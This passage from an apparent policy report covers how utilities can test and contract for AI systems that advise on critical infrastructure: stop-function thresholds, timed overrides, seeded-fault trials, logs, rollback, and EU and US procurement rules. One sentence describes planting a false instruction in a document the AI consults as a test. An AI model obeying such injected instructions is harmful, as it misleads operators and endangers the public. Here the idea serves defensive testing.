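| Override time | 15% | 80 | 90 |
| Wrong advice caught | 15% | 90 | 100 |
| Premise correction | 10% | 100 | 100 |
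| Price | 10% | 90 | 60 |
| **Weighted average** | | **82.5** | **80.5** |

Supplier A now wins, although nobody can stop its system. A manager who sees only the total of 82.5 would think the product was good all round. Raising the weight of the stop function from 10% to 12%, and shrinking the others in proportion, would make supplier B the winner, but the purchasing department could hardly explain why 12% is right and 10% is wrong. A higher weight would not solve the problem, because a supplier could still offset a missing stop function with enough accuracy or a large enough discount.

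Supplier A's system made only a quarter as many mistakes in shadow mode, when the sensors were working. That result doesn't show that the waterworks would seldom need to stop it. If a level sensor sticks, the system may give wrong advice for hours, and the reservoir could overflow.

The waterworks should apply the thresholds first and use weights only to choose among the suppliers that pass. It can also let supplier A repair the stop function and retake the test, or buy A's system for advice only, with no connection for sending commands. An advice-only system would leave nothing running after a stop, and the waterworks would get the more accurate advice. But operators would have to carry out every action themselves, so they would need to repeat the timed override.

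A hard threshold makes sense for a stop function, but it is statistically crude. A system with two misses in 46 trials fails and a system with one passes, though the difference could easily be luck. A buyer might allow a retest after such a narrow failure, with more faults and different ones, if its tender said so from the start.

### How existing tools compare

Gaube and colleagues offer a template for documenting oversight. Users describe the task, the AI system, the people and the organisation. For each layer of oversight, they set out who monitors what, how those people assess risks and decide, and how they can intervene. In the air traffic control example, the completed template lists unclear responsibilities between controllers and their supervisor, and excessive controller workload, as possible reasons for oversight to fail. Entries like these give buyers good material for test scenarios.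 The template has no pass marks, and users may leave out or change any item, so a well-completed one shows that a supplier has thought about oversight but not that the oversight works. Gaube and colleagues list evaluating oversight as an open problem.

The five assurance criteria in *SoK* are closer to a test plan. One is the time from the start of unsafe AI behaviour to its containment, including the time people take to interpret an alert, escalate it, approve a response and confirm that it worked. The timed override measures nearly the same thing. Another requires explanations that help operators decide whether to trust a recommendation, escalate it, override it or fall back. The rest cover attacks, the supply chain and incident response, which the table of six requirements mostly leaves out. A buyer could partly fill this gap by planting a false instruction in a document that the AI system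 consults and including the resulting advice in the seeded-fault trial. *SoK* sets no thresholds and describes its criteria as analytical requirements, not a complete compliance framework.

Industrial buyers already use factory acceptance tests, in which the supplier shows before delivery that the equipment meets the specification. Buyers can easily add the stop test and the premise-correction test to these. The other four tests need the buyer's plant data or crews.

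A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Unlike a table of results, it can include the reasons why 46 simulator trials are relevant to a real night shift. *Measurement sufficiency versus completeness*, a paper on modernising nuclear control rooms, proposes building the case from repeated evaluations of early prototypes. The supplier usually writes the argument and selects the evidence, so the buyer should add its own test results, including the bad ones.

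Nuclear licensing also offers a close precedent for matching each claim with a test and a pass mark. The design documents of NuScale, a maker of small reactors, define a "design commitment" as a part of the design description that must be verified against acceptance criteria through inspections, tests and analyses. If a plant has several reactor modules, a shared test on the first can count for the others. Utilities could likewise share a stop test if they buy the same version of the software and connect it identically. Each would need its own seeded-fault trial, because their operators, instruments and staffing differ.

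NIST's planned profile for critical infrastructure may provide common wording for such requirements. According to *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), the profile should help operators communicate their requirements in a form that developers and others in the supply chain can act on. Until it exists, a small utility will find it hard to write a test plan alone and might do better to develop one with neighbouring utilities.

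Test results also go out of date when the supplier updates the model or experienced operators leave. Langer and colleagues do not specify how often to repeat such tests. An automated stop test takes little enough effort to run after every update. A seeded-fault trial with eight operators takes 40 hours of their time, so the buyer might repeat it once a year and after major changes, provided the contract obliges the supplier to take part.

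## What can a contract secure, and where does procurement fall short?

Suppliers keep retraining their models and adding features after the sale, so the contract has to cover the product's whole life, not only the version the buyer tested.

Buyers have the most bargaining power before they sign. Once a waterworks has connected an AI system to its pumps and trained its staff on it, changing suppliers is slow and expensive, and the supplier can charge for any new term. Buyers subject to EU procurement law also generally have to run a new tender before they can substantially change a signed contract.

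### Seven terms to settle before signing

The table gives possible terms for a waterworks that is buying a pump scheduler. The figures are invented.

| Term | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Logs | The utility receives a live copy of every input, recommendation, command and override, in a format it can read without the supplier's software |
| Notice of changes | The supplier gives 30 days' notice of any change to the model and describes what will be different |
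| Refusal and rollback | The utility may refuse a change; the supplier keeps the previous version usable for 12 months and restores it within four hours of a request |
| Repeat tests | A new version stays in shadow mode until it has passed the tests that the old one passed |
| Running without the supplier | The system, or an agreed fallback, works for 30 days with no connection to the supplier |
| Incidents | The supplier reports within 24 hours any failure at another customer's site that could happen here, and preserves the evidence |
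| Liability | The supplier may not blame an operator for failing to override unless the operator had the information, the controls and the time to do so |

If only the supplier holds the logs, the waterworks would have to ask the company whose product may have caused an overflow for the evidence about it. The log should record the model version and inputs behind each recommendation. Otherwise engineers can't tell whether an error came from a recent update or a stuck sensor.

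A utility that refuses changes may miss security fixes, so the contract can require the supplier to deliver these fixes separately from changes to the model. Rollback is harder to promise because many suppliers build on a language model rented from another company, which may retire the old version regardless of the utility's contract. A utility can still buy such a product, but should use it only for work that can stop without notice.

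Repeating the seeded-fault trial after each monthly update would take 480 hours of operators' time a year, at 40 hours per trial. Limiting model changes to two a year in the contract would reduce this to 80 hours. Security fixes in between would need only the stop test and the premise-correction test, which don't involve operators.

A supplier may go bankrupt or lose its cloud service for days. Software buyers often have a third party keep a copy of the source code, but this helps little with a large hosted model if the utility lacks the computers and staff to run it, and a tested fallback is more useful. The contract should also bar the supplier from switching the system off during a payment dispute.

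Liability is probably the hardest term to negotiate. Suppliers commonly cap theirs at around a year's fees, which may be a tiny fraction of the damage from a flood. They may also argue that the operator should have overridden the bad advice, which would make the operator the "moral crumple zone" that Elish described. Under the wording in the table, a supplier could still blame an operator who ignored a clear warning for ten minutes, but not one whose screen hid the false premise or whose stop button left commands running.

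This wording doesn't fully protect operators. They aren't parties to the supply contract, and the utility that employs them may still discipline them. The utility has to make them a separate promise, for instance in an agreement with their union.

People injured by the system may have their own claims. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive makes producers liable to individuals harmed by their defective software, and a contract can't exclude this liability. The directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It doesn't cover the utility's own losses, so the utility still depends largely on the contract to recover them.

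### The EU model clauses

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are a template that buyers can attach to a larger agreement. They repeat the AI Act's list of what overseers must be able to do, including overriding an output and stopping the system. These requirements apply from delivery until the contract ends, so an update that disabled the stop function would breach the contract.

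The buyer can have the supplier test the system in the buyer's own environment. The buyer can also carry out an audit once a year or after a "substantial modification", with access to the supplier's staff and premises. If the audit finds a breach, the supplier must fix it by a reasonable deadline and can't charge for its help with the audit.

Buyers can apply the clauses even to algorithmic systems that don't count as AI under the Act. A utility could therefore attach them to advisory software such as GridOptions, which the Act's high-risk rules probably don't cover. The utility would then have a contractual right to logs and a stop function that the law doesn't give it.

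The clauses are weaker on changes. They don't require advance notice of an update or give the buyer a right to refuse it or return to the old version. A change counts as a substantial modification only if the supplier had not foreseen it in its original assessment, so a planned monthly retraining might not count even if it altered the advice. Live access to the logs is optional. Without it, the supplier has to hand them over when the contract ends, though an auditor could presumably ask for them sooner.

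An optional clause on explanations is meant for people affected by a decision, so it does little to help an operator who wants to correct a premise. The supplier's indemnity covers claims over intellectual property, data protection and similar rights, but not physical damage such as a flooded street.

Sanchez-Graells objects in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that the clauses set no substantive requirements of their own but leave them to annexes. The annex on human oversight contains only an instruction to describe the measures there. The waterworks could use this annex to set its pass marks for the stop test and the premise-correction test, but a buyer that has not developed such tests would sign a contract with no substantive requirements for human oversight.

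### M-25-22 and later US rules

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), the US government's main text on buying AI. Its rules on testing by the buyer are stronger than those in the EU clauses. Contracts must let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter. For its own evaluations, the agency must use data it has defined, which should resemble real operating data as closely as possible. The vendor should not have access to these data, which makes it harder to tune the product to the test.

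M-25-22's provisions on system changes are mostly recommendations. It encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before release, or that the vendor roll it back if it does not meet them. Agencies "should consider" asking for notice before a vendor adds new features.

The memo treats AI as high-impact if its output is the main basis for decisions with a significant effect on critical infrastructure. Contracts for such uses must comply with the risk practices in a companion memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), which include human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe. Some federal agencies run infrastructure. For example, the Western Area Power Administration operates transmission lines across the western and central US. It is part of the Energy Department, so the memo should apply to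 its purchases.

M-25-22 still appeared to be in force in early December 2026. The main additions to it concern large language models, and many deal with political neutrality. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies in December 2025 to buy models that follow two such principles, and the Department of Energy (2026) added this requirement to its own purchasing policy. The Pentagon issued guidance on the same subject in October (Harper, 2026). Hickok (2026) criticises the December memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for applying too little scrutiny to existing contracts. The memo also does little for control rooms, because a politically neutral model can still recommend opening the wrong breaker.

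A more relevant clause comes from the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts for the whole federal government. It took effect on 19 October 2026 and covers only language models, so it would apply to a chatbot that advises operators but not to a reinforcement-learning pump controller. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government may suspend use of the model at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the supplier had dealt with performance issues. This right belongs to the government as the customer, and an agency would still have to pass it on to the operator on shift.

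The supplier must also report, within seven days, any material change that substantially weakens the model's safety guardrails or degrades its performance. That is slow for a control room, where operators who receive 20 recommendations a day could get 140 from the worsened model before anyone told them. If the government ends a contract because the supplier has failed, the supplier has to pay the cost of removing the system only up to 25% of the affected order, or $100,000 on a $400,000 order.

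### Contestability as something to deliver

*Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) made 17 recommendations on government AI after a workshop with officials, technology companies and advocates. It recommends that contracts require contestability as a core feature and that suppliers not be allowed to use trade secrets to frustrate a challenge. A system must be able to reproduce a disputed decision from the same inputs, which means keeping records and old versions. Agencies should test the contestability features on realistic cases before deployment and again after any non-trivial change. They should also have an "off-ramp", a way to give up automation if the system proves insufficiently contestable.

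The recommendations concern decisions about individuals, such as benefit claims, but they also cover software that only supports a human decision. Landau and colleagues give the example of a loan officer who may approve only applicants with credit scores above 580. If the software assigns a score of 580, the officer has nothing left to decide. The same can happen to an operator who must follow every recommendation rated above 90% confidence.

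Reproducibility would help operators mainly after the shift, when engineers could rerun a disputed recommendation with the premise corrected. The GSA's June draft exempted trade secrets from the supplier's documentation duties, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

| Term | European Commission clauses | Vought, M-25-22 | Landau and colleagues |
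|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | Required; live access optional | Access for monitoring required | Thorough records required |
| Notice of changes | New documents after a substantial modification | Agencies should consider it | Documentation of changes |
| Refusal and rollback | No | Rollback encouraged | No, but old versions kept |
| Repeat tests | Supplier reassesses; buyer may audit | Regular evaluation required | After non-trivial changes |
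| Running without the supplier | No | Agencies should keep necessary components available | An off-ramp from automation |
| Incidents | Reporting procedures, without a deadline | No specific duty | No |
| Liability for physical damage | No | No | No |

None of these texts obliges a private utility to put anything in its contracts. The EU clauses are non-binding templates for public organisations, as Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* explains, so even a city-owned waterworks does not have to use them. Private companies can copy them, and IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* describes them as fast becoming a source of best practice for private contracts. M-25-22 binds only federal agencies, the GSA clause binds companies whose government contracts include it, and the contestability recommendations are not binding.

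Private grid companies in North America have one binding rule on purchasing. NERC's supply-chain standard, CIP-013, requires them to plan how suppliers of important control systems will report security incidents and disclose known vulnerabilities. It doesn't prescribe contract terms, and it covers cyber security, not bad advice from AI systems.

### Buyers without the skill or the weight

A good contract clause is of little use if the buyer can't tell whether the supplier is complying with it. A United Nations working group found that states know less than private companies about how AI works, and that purchasing staff have little time to question suppliers' claims, findings that Sanchez-Graells calls unsurprising in *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement*. Britain's National Audit Office likewise found that the government has too few people with digital commercial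 skills. An experienced pump buyer, for example, may not realise that a log is nearly worthless if it omits the model's version number.

Large suppliers also resist some contract terms. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that Palantir, a data-analysis company, asked the GSA to withdraw its proposed rule. Palantir argued that a company offering a platform can't be responsible for models it doesn't control. Other companies warned that they might have to sell to the government outside the GSA. A small waterworks has far less bargaining power than the US government, and might get only the supplier's standard contract.

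Even so, the GSA dispute gives buyers some idea of what they can get. The agency dropped most of the contested language on neutrality (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*), but it kept the right to suspend use and removed the condition attached to that right. Suppliers' reported objections were mostly about neutrality, open models and responsibility for other companies' products. One industry group also said that its members could not always compel the disclosure of a model's intermediate steps. A utility may therefore find it easier to get a list of checkable premises, which ordinary software can produce, than an account of the model's reasoning.

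Cost is a further problem for small utilities. If testing the product cost $150,000 and trials with the utility's own operators cost another $50,000, a small waterworks might need years of energy savings to recover the $200,000.

### Procurement as regulation

Sanchez-Graells makes a more fundamental objection in *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 paper on the British government. He argues that the government's approach, which he calls "regulation by contract", rests on two assumptions that often fail for AI: that the public buyer is in a stronger position than the contractor, and that the buyer makes the rules the contractor follows. He argues that in practice buyers rely on standards written by industry, while suppliers have more say than buyers in setting benchmarks and control the assessments of their own products. The buyer also has to discipline both the supplier and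 the public body that uses the system. He proposes an independent authority instead.

His argument is about public bodies, but the last point applies equally to a private utility. A contract can give the waterworks the right to refuse an update, but nobody can make it use that right. If the update promises lower electricity bills, managers may skip the repeat tests, and the supplier is unlikely to complain. The people living below the reservoir bear much of the risk, yet they usually can't enforce a contract between two companies and may never see it.

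### Sharing the work

Joint purchasing reduces each buyer's costs and some of the imbalance in bargaining power. If ten waterworks jointly bought the same version of the $150,000 product test and each ran its own $50,000 operator trials, each would pay $65,000 instead of $200,000. Nuclear utilities already share some of this work through the Nuclear Procurement Issues Corporation, whose members audit suppliers jointly and use each other's results. Buyers can also share contract terms. The GSA clause, as Alston & Bird note, is intended for government-wide contracts, so individual agencies don't have to negotiate their own version.

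Shared test centres would help with skills as well as costs. The European Union co-funds CitCom.ai, a network of facilities where companies can test AI for cities, including energy and transport systems, under realistic conditions. A centre like this could run the stop test and the premise-correction test for many buyers. But it would have to work for the buyers and publish failures, because a supplier that commissions its own tests can withhold bad results.

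Certification lets buyers rely on a certificate instead of repeating a test. Industrial buyers are used to this because independent bodies certify safety controllers against the international standard IEC 61508. A similar certificate for AI systems could cover the stop path and the logs. It couldn't show that a particular night crew would notice wrong advice, and it would need to be renewed when the model changed.

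Regulator-approved clauses answer more of Sanchez-Graells's objection, because the regulator, not the buyer, would make the rules. Under European data protection law, companies that send personal data abroad can already use standard clauses adopted by the European Commission, and may add terms that don't contradict them. An energy or water regulator could approve similar clauses on logs, rollback and the protection of operators, and make them compulsory for systems that can endanger people. A supplier could then no longer win a contract by persuading a small utility to drop them.

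The regulator would still have to check that utilities use their contractual rights. An inspector could ask for the date of the last model update, the record of the stop test that followed, and the name of the person who could have refused the update. If a water utility can't produce these, the contract has probably not changed how it runs its pumps.
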